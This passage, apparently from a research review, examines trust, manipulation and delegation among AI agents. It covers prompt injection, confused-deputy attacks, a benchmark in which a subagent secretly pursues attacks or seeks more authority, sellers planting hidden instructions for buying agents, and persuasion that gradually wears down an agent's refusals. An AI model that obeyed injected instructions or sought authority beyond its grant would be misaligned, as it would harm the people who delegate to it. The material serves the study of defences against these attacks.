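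AI judges also draw the boundary inconsistently. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated 200 journeys by agents in a simulated city. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.648 on whether an agent was heading for its goal, but only 0.204 on how far it had resisted manipulation.

### What a manipulator can target

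A manipulator of the shop owner's agent has four main targets:

- Displayed identity. An agent can pose as a different model, or as the product of a company that the delegator trusts.
- Reported evidence. It can supply false test results, invented reviews or made-up faults in a competitor's work.
- The delegator's reasoning. Pressure, fear or sheer repetition can change how a delegator weighs facts that it already has.
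- Instructions hidden in messages. A web page, email or report can contain text that the delegator should read as information but obeys as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

One attack may have several targets. A fake certificate, for example, is false evidence that also lets its holder impersonate someone else. Distinguishing the targets still helps in choosing a defence, because an agent that has proved its identity can still report a false test result, and a better test won't catch an instruction hidden in the report.

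### The confused deputy

Hidden instructions do the most damage when the agent that obeys them holds powerful permissions. The classic case long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing file named it as the destination for some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

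*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) generalises the story into a definition. A confused deputy exists when a requester who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it also covers a user who accidentally types the wrong file name. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the manipulative version for AI agents, in which injected content leads an agent to use its legitimate authority in an unintended way, for an attacker's goal.

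One remedy is for the deputy to act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, but it should refuse because the employee doesn't have access. This rule is too strict for the compiler, which has to write statistics that its users aren't allowed to write. A more flexible remedy is a "capability", which names a file and carries the right to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler keeps its own for the statistics. A user who has no right to the billing file can't pass the compiler a capability for it.

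According to *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), capabilities solve the problem for a single request, but an agent in a longer process may hold several unrelated authorities at once. For example, a coding agent that works for the shop owner and a dentist might hold passwords to both their websites. The paper proposes that every later step may use only a subset of the authority the request began with. A job that starts with the shop owner could then never reach the dentist's patient records, however many agents handled it.

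AI agents complicate this further. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that authority is spread across people, companies and agents, and that the malicious request arrives as content in a document or email rather than as an explicit command. The subset rule therefore can't stop every attack. If a malicious email persuades the shop owner's agent to delete her booking page, the agent is using authority she granted for a job she started. She has good reason to authorise little, because the rule limits the damage to what she authorised.

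### Trusting a label

An orchestrator that chooses among subagents usually sees a label for each, such as the name of its model. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested whether such labels affect what orchestrators let subagents do. Their benchmark, TRUSTFORK, contains 1,890 tasks, such as freeing disk space with a cleaning tool that somebody has tampered with. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so it has to authorise one of four subagents to do it. One subagent privately aims to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more authority, while the other three serve the user. Mao and colleagues obtained 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, which combined eight models with up to three "harnesses", the software that connects an orchestrator to its subagents.

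When another subagent contradicted risky advice, orchestrators still acted on the advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across the systems. In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

The 72.0% figure describes a small part of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, less than 3% of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. More often, the orchestrator received no evidence against any response. This happened in 73.2% of tasks when it could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. Acting on contradicted advice also didn't always cause damage. Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 acted on it in 92% and 100% of cases, yet had the lowest scores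 for final harm among the eight models in the same harness.

Objections helped most when they came early. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

In some tasks, subagents were labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family or to another. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were swapped. The share of tasks in which the risky response governed the work rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

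Some of the increase may come from changes in the subagents themselves. Each risk scenario has 63 tasks, one for every combination of seven ways to display identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. Each combination therefore appears with only one set of subagents. In Mao and colleagues' printed example of a swapped family label, the subagents behind the labels also change, from a mix of model families to four copies of one model. A cleaner test would change only the labels.

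### Three defences against misleading labels

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hides the labels, the second keeps them and proves they are genuine, and the third requires a check before any subagent changes the files. The table shows harm scores at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
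|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues call hiding labels the most consistent defence because it improved 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses). For example, orchestrators overlooked fewer risks. But final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two.

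Proving that the labels were genuine raised harm in all three, though by only 0.2 in OpenClaw. A signed credential can prove which model a subagent runs on, and that proof made the orchestrator surer of the model's identity. But the model's identity had little to do with the risk, which came from the goal somebody had given the subagent.

The forced check hardly reduced harm in OpenCode and more than doubled the average time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds. In OpenClaw, the orchestrator often had nothing to check against, because it received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks.

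Hiding labels also has a drawback that these tasks don't measure. The subagents had no track record, so the orchestrator lost little when their identities were hidden. But a delegator that learns from experience has to recognise subagents it has used before. It could keep its records under neutral names, so that they show that "B" failed last week but not which company made it.

### Sellers that mislead buying agents

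Bansal and colleagues published their market experiment in October 2025, using models that now have successors. In one part, a business could show customers' agents a manipulative description of itself. The descriptions used fake credentials, invented popularity, fear of competitors, or hidden instructions in a weaker or stronger form. They compared the payments these businesses received with those received by a business with an honest description.

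| Buying agent's model | Fake credentials, invented popularity, fear of competitors | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Stronger form won 1.6 of 3 possible payments in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments |
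| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially with fake credentials and invented popularity | Often all payments |

A low figure doesn't always mean resistance. Another model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but it rarely managed to pay anyone.

A model that resisted lies could still favor the first offer it received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every deceptive tactic, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer 100% of the time, as did GPT-4o. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when it was buying contractors' services, and it chose the third offer only 13.3% of the time. The order of businesses in the search results made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4.1, so Bansal and colleagues attribute the preference for first offers to models accepting an adequate offer before others arrive.

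Agents' habit of accepting early offers may explain why more choice left customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to receive a poor offer early and take it. The marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together. This would help customers' agents by removing the reward for speed, and nobody would have to decide whether a fast seller is a manipulator.

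### Resistance that wears down

An agent that rejects a bad suggestion may still give in later. Sinha and colleagues simulated a simplified New York in which 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to persuade them to take routes past advertising billboards. The Blue agents couldn't see who was Red. All of them ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers retrained over ten rounds to resist bad advice and arrive more often.

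Blue agents refused more than 90% of direct suggestions to go to a billboard, but 70.7% of them still visited one in the safest round. In a separate analysis of 1,500 journeys, 84.6% of the agents that initially rejected a harmful suggestion eventually gave in. Among agents with a single Red contact, 56.6% visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those with several.

An agent that refuses most bad suggestions can still be likely to accept one eventually. If it has a 90% chance of refusing each suggestion, independently of the others, it will accept at least one of ten in about 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test that records only the agent's first answer would miss this.

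The figures probably overstate what persuasion achieved, because Sinha and colleagues count any visit to a billboard as a success for the Red agents. An agent that loses its way travels further, passes more billboards and meets more Red agents, whether or not they persuade it. Some of the gap between agents with one contact and agents with several may therefore come from longer journeys. The results also come from one small model family on one map.

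Retraining helped only partly. The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the tenth round, but the eighth round was the safest. Refusing more advice doesn't solve the problem, because Blue agents also needed directions from one another. A delegator might do better to remember who made a bad suggestion and discount that agent's later advice, as the agents in Chen's escape room did when they directed more checks at an unreliable teammate.

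### Whether trust and exposure rise together

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, October 2025) claims that more trust between agents makes them more successful but also more exposed, which it calls the trust-vulnerability paradox. If this holds generally, a delegator can protect itself from manipulation only by giving up some of the benefit of working with others.

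In their experiment, a "custodian" agent holds sensitive information and a "seeker" agent asks for help with a task. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needs the total payroll to plan a budget, and the custodian may also send names and individual salaries. Sharing more than the task needs counts as overexposure. Xu and colleagues set the custodian's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded 1,488 conversations over 19 scenarios. The table shows how often overexposure occurred with four models in the main software framework.

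| Custodian's model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues set trust as a number rather than letting it develop from experience in the conversations. That number also controlled how strictly the custodian guarded information, how readily it refused, and whether it added details about individuals. Part of the rise in exposure is therefore built into the experiment. It shows that looser disclosure rules lead to more disclosure, which is a weaker claim than the paradox.

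The claim that trust improves success has even less evidence behind it. Xu and colleagues report success rates of about 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71 for Llama 3 8B, but these are identical to its exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success shows exposure. Without a separate measure of whether the seeker completed its task, the experiment can't establish that trust had a benefit to weigh against the leaks.

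Success and leakage may also be hard to separate in some scenarios. When a seeker asks for an access code to repair a submarine, handing over the code might be both the success and the leak. Comparing this case with the payroll case suggests when a trade-off is inherent and when it comes from design. In the payroll case, the budget needs only a total, so a custodian that can send only totals would be just as useful at any level of trust. Individual salaries leak because the design lets the custodian send them. The submarine repair requires the code, so the custodian has to accept some risk. A single-use code would reduce the possible loss, but a dishonest seeker could still misuse it once.

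Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so trusting more means accepting more exposure. The delegator decides separately how much to expose by choosing which permissions and information to hand over.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, both of which weakened the link between trust and exposure. Splitting sensitive information among several custodians cut exposure at high trust from 71% to 38% for Llama and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek. At low trust it raised exposure, from 5% to 15% for Llama and from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek, apparently because the custodians exchanged extra messages that the strict measure counted as slight leaks. Adding a "guardian" agent that reviewed the custodian's messages before they were sent reduced exposure at high trust to 36% for Llama and 40% for DeepSeek. With either defence, over a third of high-trust conversations still revealed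 too much.

### Permissions that depend on trust

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) reply in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* that a system can break the paradox by tying permissions to several kinds of trust at once. They consider an agent that behaves agreeably to gain trust and then misuses it. A delegator that judges only by agreeableness would keep giving this agent more authority.

Their system keeps five scores for each agent: for the accuracy of its claims, its cooperative behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to others, and its compliance with institutional rules. Every interaction includes checks that raise or lower the scores. A failure counts for more than a success, so an agent that passes a check with probability *r* settles at a score of

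*r* / (*r* + *ω*(1 − *r*)),

where *ω* is the weight of a failure relative to a success. With *ω* at 3, an agent that is accurate 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and one that is accurate 30% of the time at about 0.13.

A low score for accuracy also lowers the scores that depend on it, and the system combines all five into an average that stays close to the lowest. In the version that Nipu and colleagues simulate, equal weights would keep this average below about 1.31 times the lowest score. An agent that scored 0.13 for accuracy would then average at most 0.17, however agreeable it was. It would automatically lose any permission that requires 0.55, because the system rechecks every permission at each step.

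In the simulation, an agent's accuracy dropped from about 90% to 30% after 80 steps, while its behaviour stayed agreeable. On average, the system withdrew the agent's permission 3.1 steps after the drop.

The proof is sound if every kind of trust has a check that reveals something about it, an assumption that Nipu and colleagues state. But manipulators try to corrupt such checks, and the orchestrators that Mao and colleagues tested often had no contradicting evidence to put into a score. The simulation contains no language models and no measure of task success, so it can't show that the system keeps the benefits of trust while removing the exposure.

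Withdrawing a permission after three steps may be too late if a subagent needs only one to delete a file. Like any record of past work, the scores also can't identify a delegate that behaves well until it gets a large job. Fast withdrawal can also hurt honest agents. After 80 steps at 90% accuracy, two failures in a row lower the accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.68, yet half of the simulated agents lost their permission within two steps of the change. The threshold must therefore be close to an honest agent's normal score, so some honest agents would probably lose permissions after a few unlucky failures. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

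Who can run the checks depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents of several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no common authority. A company can test its own subagents on all five counts. The shop owner can't inspect a stranger's testing agent in the same way, and may have to rely on evidence the stranger supplies. Her agent can still decide what to hand over. For example, it could give the tester a copy of the booking page with invented customers, which would limit the loss even if the tester had fooled it completely.

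## Unequal vulnerability between delegator and delegate

A testing agent that leaks the names on a booking page does little harm to a barber and a great deal to a fertility clinic. The agent's record looks the same to both, but the clinic is more exposed. A delegator can also be more exposed than the delegate it hires, in four ways:

- **Size of the possible loss.** If the booking page breaks on a Saturday, the shop owner loses a day's customers, while the coding company risks one small fee.
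- **Information.** The coding company knows its own costs and how good its work usually is. The shop owner knows neither, and if her agent has let slip the most she would pay, the company knows that too.
- **Capability.** Her agent may run on a cheap model and the company's on an expensive one, so that hers gives way sooner on the price.
- **Power to retaliate or leave.** The company can drop her and keep its thousand other customers. She may have nowhere to go if only its agent can edit her site. She can't usefully punish the agent either, since a program has no money to lose.

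These inequalities often occur together, but not always. A hospital, for example, may have a great deal to lose but also have a large legal department. Sometimes the delegate is more vulnerable, as when a one-person coding business uses a week of computing on a job before a big customer decides whether to pay.

### Why one trust score doesn't suit everyone

Sometimes a delegator can't check the work, and has to choose between delegating unchecked and not delegating at all. Let *G* be its gain if the work is sound, *L* its loss if the work is faulty, and *p* the probability that the work is sound. Delegating brings in *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and not delegating brings in nothing. Delegating is therefore worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

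*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The two-thirds threshold in the trust game is a case of this, with 5 to gain and 10 to lose.

Suppose the barber and the clinic each gain 5 from a working page, but the barber loses 5 from a faulty one and the clinic loses 95. The barber breaks even with an agent that is right 50% of the time, while the clinic needs one that is right 95% of the time. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the barber gains 4 per job on average and the clinic loses 5. A platform could publish an accurate score of 90% for this agent, but if it also labelled every agent above 85% as trusted, the label would mislead the clinic.

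The clinic can still use the agent if it limits the agent's permissions to cap its own loss below 45, which brings its break-even point under 90%. It may also find a way to check the work after all. If a check costs 1 and catches every fault, and the clinic discards faulty work, it earns 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 per job. The barber earns 4 without checking, so the clinic earns 0.5 less per job because it is more vulnerable, even if no fault ever reaches its patients.

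The clinic also needs far more evidence than the barber. An agent that is right only half the time has a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five straight successes are decent evidence that an agent is good enough for the barber. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row, so the clinic needs a record about twelve times as long. The formula counts only average takings, so a business that one failure would bankrupt should require a success rate above its break-even point.

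### What the other side knows

A buyer's agent may need to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) uses this example to show that an agent's own side and its opponent should not receive the same information. The buyer's agent needs the $1,000 limit to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that knew the limit could use it to decide how much to demand.

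In the experiments, each of ten models bargained against copies of itself. In one game, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a single item. Under "coarse" disclosure, the agents learned only whether a price existed that would benefit both. Under "full" disclosure, they learned each other's exact limits. The score was 1 for an equal split of the gains and 0 for no agreement. In negotiations of up to six messages, full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57, but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure cut Claude Opus 5.5's gains from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. Buyers and sellers named prices that didn't meet, even when they could have traded profitably.

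In these comparisons, each side learned the other's limit, so the figures don't show what a buyer loses when only her limit leaks. But they suggest that a marketplace can often tell agents that a deal is possible without revealing the other side's limit.

### The power to walk away

One standard model of bargaining gives each side what it could get elsewhere, plus half of what the deal adds. Say the page is worth 100 to the shop owner and costs the coding company 20 to make, leaving 80 to share. If neither has an alternative, each gains 40 and the price is 60. If she could gain 50 from another supplier, she gains 65 here and pays only 35. If instead the company could gain 50 from another customer, it gains 65 here and she pays 85.

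A principal benefits from this leverage only if its agent uses it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good AI buyers' and sellers' alternatives were and how much time pressure they faced, and found that they mostly ignored both. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. A shop owner might therefore do little better with three other offers than with none. The test used models such as GPT-4.1, and newer ones may make more use of an advantage.

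### Baier's test

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", nine years before Mayer and colleagues also defined it by vulnerability. One person trusts another with something she values, and he has some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion makes him useful, but it also lets him pass off an abuse as an honest mistake.

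Baier complains that moral philosophers have mostly studied contracts between near equals, who can spell out their terms and keep their risks small. Much of life depends on trust between unequals, such as parents and children or employers and employees. She argues that to judge whether such trust is sensible and decent, one has to look at the power each party has in the relationship and would have without it.

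Baier's main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's care to his wife. He may rely on her fear of losing the children and his financial support, while she may rely on his not noticing when she departs from his wishes. It may be sensible for both to continue, but Baier thinks there is something morally rotten in their trust. Her test is whether the trust would survive if each knew what the other was relying on. Fear, ignorance and gullibility tend to weaken once people learn that someone is relying on these traits in them, while love, concern for a shared good and professional pride tend to survive or even grow stronger.

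A software agent may not feel fear or pride, so the test makes more sense when applied to the people and companies behind the agents. The test is then whether either principal would behave differently if each told the other what it relies on to keep the arrangement going.

The testing company may rely on the shop owner's not knowing that its agent stops after two browsers. She would cancel if she found out, so the arrangement would not survive disclosure. The shop owner may rely on random inspections, which do survive disclosure because a delegate that knows the inspection rate has more reason to work. But if the threat of inspection were all that kept the company honest, Baier would call this mere reliance, in which it is sensible to leave the other party almost no discretion. Baier does allow fear some part in other cases, such as trusting strangers not to commit crimes.

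The shop owner may also rely on the coding company not knowing that she has no other supplier. This fails the test too, because the company would raise its price if it knew, but that hardly makes her the guilty party. Baier says that someone who hides things to escape a threat may or may not be within her rights. The test can show a fault in the relationship without settling who is to blame. It also doesn't count against a buyer who hides her maximum price from a seller, since haggling doesn't entrust the seller with anything.

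Baier worried that her test covers only two parties at a time, leaving out the network around them, and that it barely applies to brief encounters. Both limits matter a good deal for AI agents, because their delegation often involves long chains and one-off jobs. Two companies that knowingly relax their checks on each other could pass the test at the shop owner's expense. To prevent this, the test would have to include everyone who depends on the arrangement.

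She also admits that terrible forms of trust could pass the test if people put up with being exploited. A customer who can't leave may learn how her supplier takes advantage of her and change nothing. Trust that survives disclosure is therefore a good sign only when the weaker party could act on what she learns.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each got a $100 budget and let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, the office chat program, and could not consult the volunteers.

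Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods in only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference between having Opus and having Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

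| Outcome | Difference with Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so using Haiku cost sellers around 13% of the average price and buyers around 12%. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, perhaps because Haiku and Opus buyers bought different things.

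Anthropic claims that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But ratings of deals that were unfair in opposite directions can also average out near the middle. If one end meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", the ratings for Haiku's losses as a buyer and as a seller would cancel out.

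Participants also ranked their whole sets of deals. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic can't rule out chance, but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to reach the usual standard of significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a real preference. The losses were also easy to overlook, perhaps $10 to $15 over the week for a Haiku user with five or six deals.

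The price differences are better established than the claim about perception, but they come from volunteers at one company who traded with colleagues using money their employer had given them. Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates might be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The number of deals is also a poor measure of benefit. In the real market, for example, an Opus agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Still, according to Anthropic, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which AI buyers and sellers negotiated over real consumer products, reached similar conclusions about larger and smaller models.

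A company that sold Haiku's service as equal to Opus's would depend on its customers' ignorance and fail Baier's test. In the experiment, the ignorance was temporary, and everyone had Opus in the market that counted.

### When non-users seemed to gain

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and knew what each colour was worth to them, but not what it was worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made moves for the player. Players decided on every turn whether to use the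 help.

Zhu and colleagues measured gains as a share of the most that a group could have gained together. Groups with access to the delegate scored 0.084 higher on this scale than groups without AI from an earlier experiment. The advisor and the coach made little difference. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor in future, and only 19% the delegate.

People who didn't use the delegate also seemed to benefit. They gained 0.218 each, compared with 0.179 for players in the earlier experiment and 0.201 for those who used it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate acted as a "market-maker", proposing larger and more valuable swaps than people usually do. A player who received such an offer could profit without using the delegate.

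The evidence for this is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value is 0.16 for the non-users' gain and 0.10 for the groups' gain. Non-users chose not to delegate, so they may have been better bargainers to begin with. Zhu and colleagues also count anyone who made all their own proposals as a non-user, even if they let the AI answer other people's. Players in the advisor games accepted almost as many AI-assisted offers, of similar value, so if good AI proposals help everyone, non-users there should have gained too. Instead, they did slightly worse than people in the earlier experiment. Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the result.

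The players also didn't know when an opponent was using AI. Zhu and colleagues warn that people who knew might bargain more defensively and the shared gains might disappear. Baier's question is close to asking whether this cooperation would survive if each side knew what it was dealing with.

### When inequality harms the weaker side

The two experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Anthropic compared people who had weak agents with people who had strong ones, while Zhu and colleagues compared people in markets that had AI agents with people in markets that had none. A Haiku user could do worse than an Opus user and still be better off than with no agent at all. For example, the owner of the broken bike may prefer selling it for $38 to keeping it, even though $65 would be better.

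The studies also measured different kinds of gain. When two agents haggle over the price of one item, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so a stronger agent gains at the weaker one's expense. In the chip game, players could increase the total gain by making better swaps. Zhu and colleagues mostly measured that total, and acknowledge that it doesn't show how evenly the players in each swap shared the gain. Everyone in a group also had access to the same model, so nobody faced an opponent with a better one.

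A weaker agent is therefore most likely to hurt its owner when the parties are dividing a fixed sum. The right to refuse limits the damage, since a chip player could decline an offer she disliked and keep her chips. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, which leaves them more exposed to poor quality and interruptions. For them, refusing a bad deal may leave them worse off than accepting it. The paper adds that the number of agents matters as well as their quality. A company that can run a thousand agents can try many approaches at once that a customer with one agent would have to try in turn.

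The more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain and found that a model's developer was a better predictor of who would gain than its capability ranking. The strongest influence on the split was how patient the prompt told the agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that their analysis explained. A firm in a hurry can tell its agent to bargain as though it had plenty of time, which costs nothing to set up. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for those sellers' higher asking prices. The right instruction may make up for a weaker model, but Liang and Xu found that the best setting varied with the model and its role in the negotiation, so a small firm would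 have to test it.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies from other researchers. One is to guarantee everyone a basic agent service. The other is to certify agents' capabilities, so that an agent can choose to deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would have kept Haiku's users from facing Opus sellers, but it would have left them with fewer people to trade with. If Zhu and colleagues are right about market-making, it would also prevent weaker agents from dealing with the opponents most likely to propose a good trade.

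## Reputation, warranties and liability in markets of AI agents

The shop owner's agent may hire a testing agent only once, so it can't build its own record of that agent's work. But other customers have hired the same agent, and a reputation system combines their reports into a score that a new customer can use. If a low score drives away future customers, the testing company also has a reason to do careful work for someone it will never deal with again.

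### Turning reports into a score

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple formula, the beta reputation score, in 2002:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad reports about an agent. An agent with no reports scores 0.5, and one with 18 good reports and no bad ones scores 19/20, or 0.95. The formula gives the probability that an agent will succeed at its next job if all success rates were equally likely before the first report and the agent's true rate never changes.

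The beta score counts a liar's report as much as an honest customer's. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from agents in good standing. Each agent divides its trust among the agents that have served it well. An agent's standing is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the standing of the agent that gave it. These standings depend on one another, so the system starts from a guess and recalculates until the numbers stop changing. Each time, it also gives a fixed part of the total standing to a few agents that the operators trusted from the start.

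Suppose the operators trust agents A and B and give them 20% of the total standing between them. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to X, which once did a small job for it. If X gives all its trust to A, X ends up with about 4% of the total standing. But if X's owner sets up another agent, Y, and X and Y give all their trust to each other, X ends up with about 9% and Y with about 8%. Colluding raters can multiply their standing only if they get some trust from outside their group. If B had given X no trust, X and Y would both have no standing, however highly they rated each other.

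### How strategic agents defeat a score

The beta formula assumes that an agent's success rate is fixed, but a strategic agent can choose when to fail. Suppose an agent does 18 small jobs honestly and then cheats on one worth 100 times as much as each of them. Its score falls only from 0.95 to 19/21, or about 0.905, because the formula gives every job the same weight. Weighting each report by the value of the job would cut the score to 19/120, or about 0.16, but only after the customer for the large job had lost its money. That customer needed a score based only on large jobs, which would have been 0.5, the same as a newcomer's, because the agent had not done any before.

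An agent's owner can also invent customers. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002 and argued that a system can't reliably stop one party from posing as many without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for false identities in ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can register an AI agent and rate other people's. The registry runs on several blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central operator. The table covers three of them from the registry's launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

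| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

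The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account. The registry also sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one false rating can move an average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Beta scores are harder to move because each report counts only once. An attacker would need 1,552 bad reports to lower the score for the same record to 0.5, but at $0.0027 each they would cost about $4.

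ERC-8004's designers expected this problem. Their specification warns against averaging all ratings and leaves users to decide which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the system for rating the reviewers doesn't exist yet, and that few ratings come with evidence of a real transaction. Requiring proof of payment would make it more expensive to smear a competitor, because the attacker would have to buy the competitor's service each time. It would do less to stop owners from praising their own agents, since the money they pay comes back to them.

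Agents with bad records can start again under new names. An agent with one good report and three bad ones has a beta score of 0.33, so it gains by returning as a newcomer with 0.5. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, the market can deter cheats from starting again only by treating newcomers worse than established agents, for example by giving them small or badly paid jobs until they have a record. This also penalises honest newcomers. A registration fee as large as the gain from cheating would also deter cheats from starting again, as would an identity that the owner can't replace.

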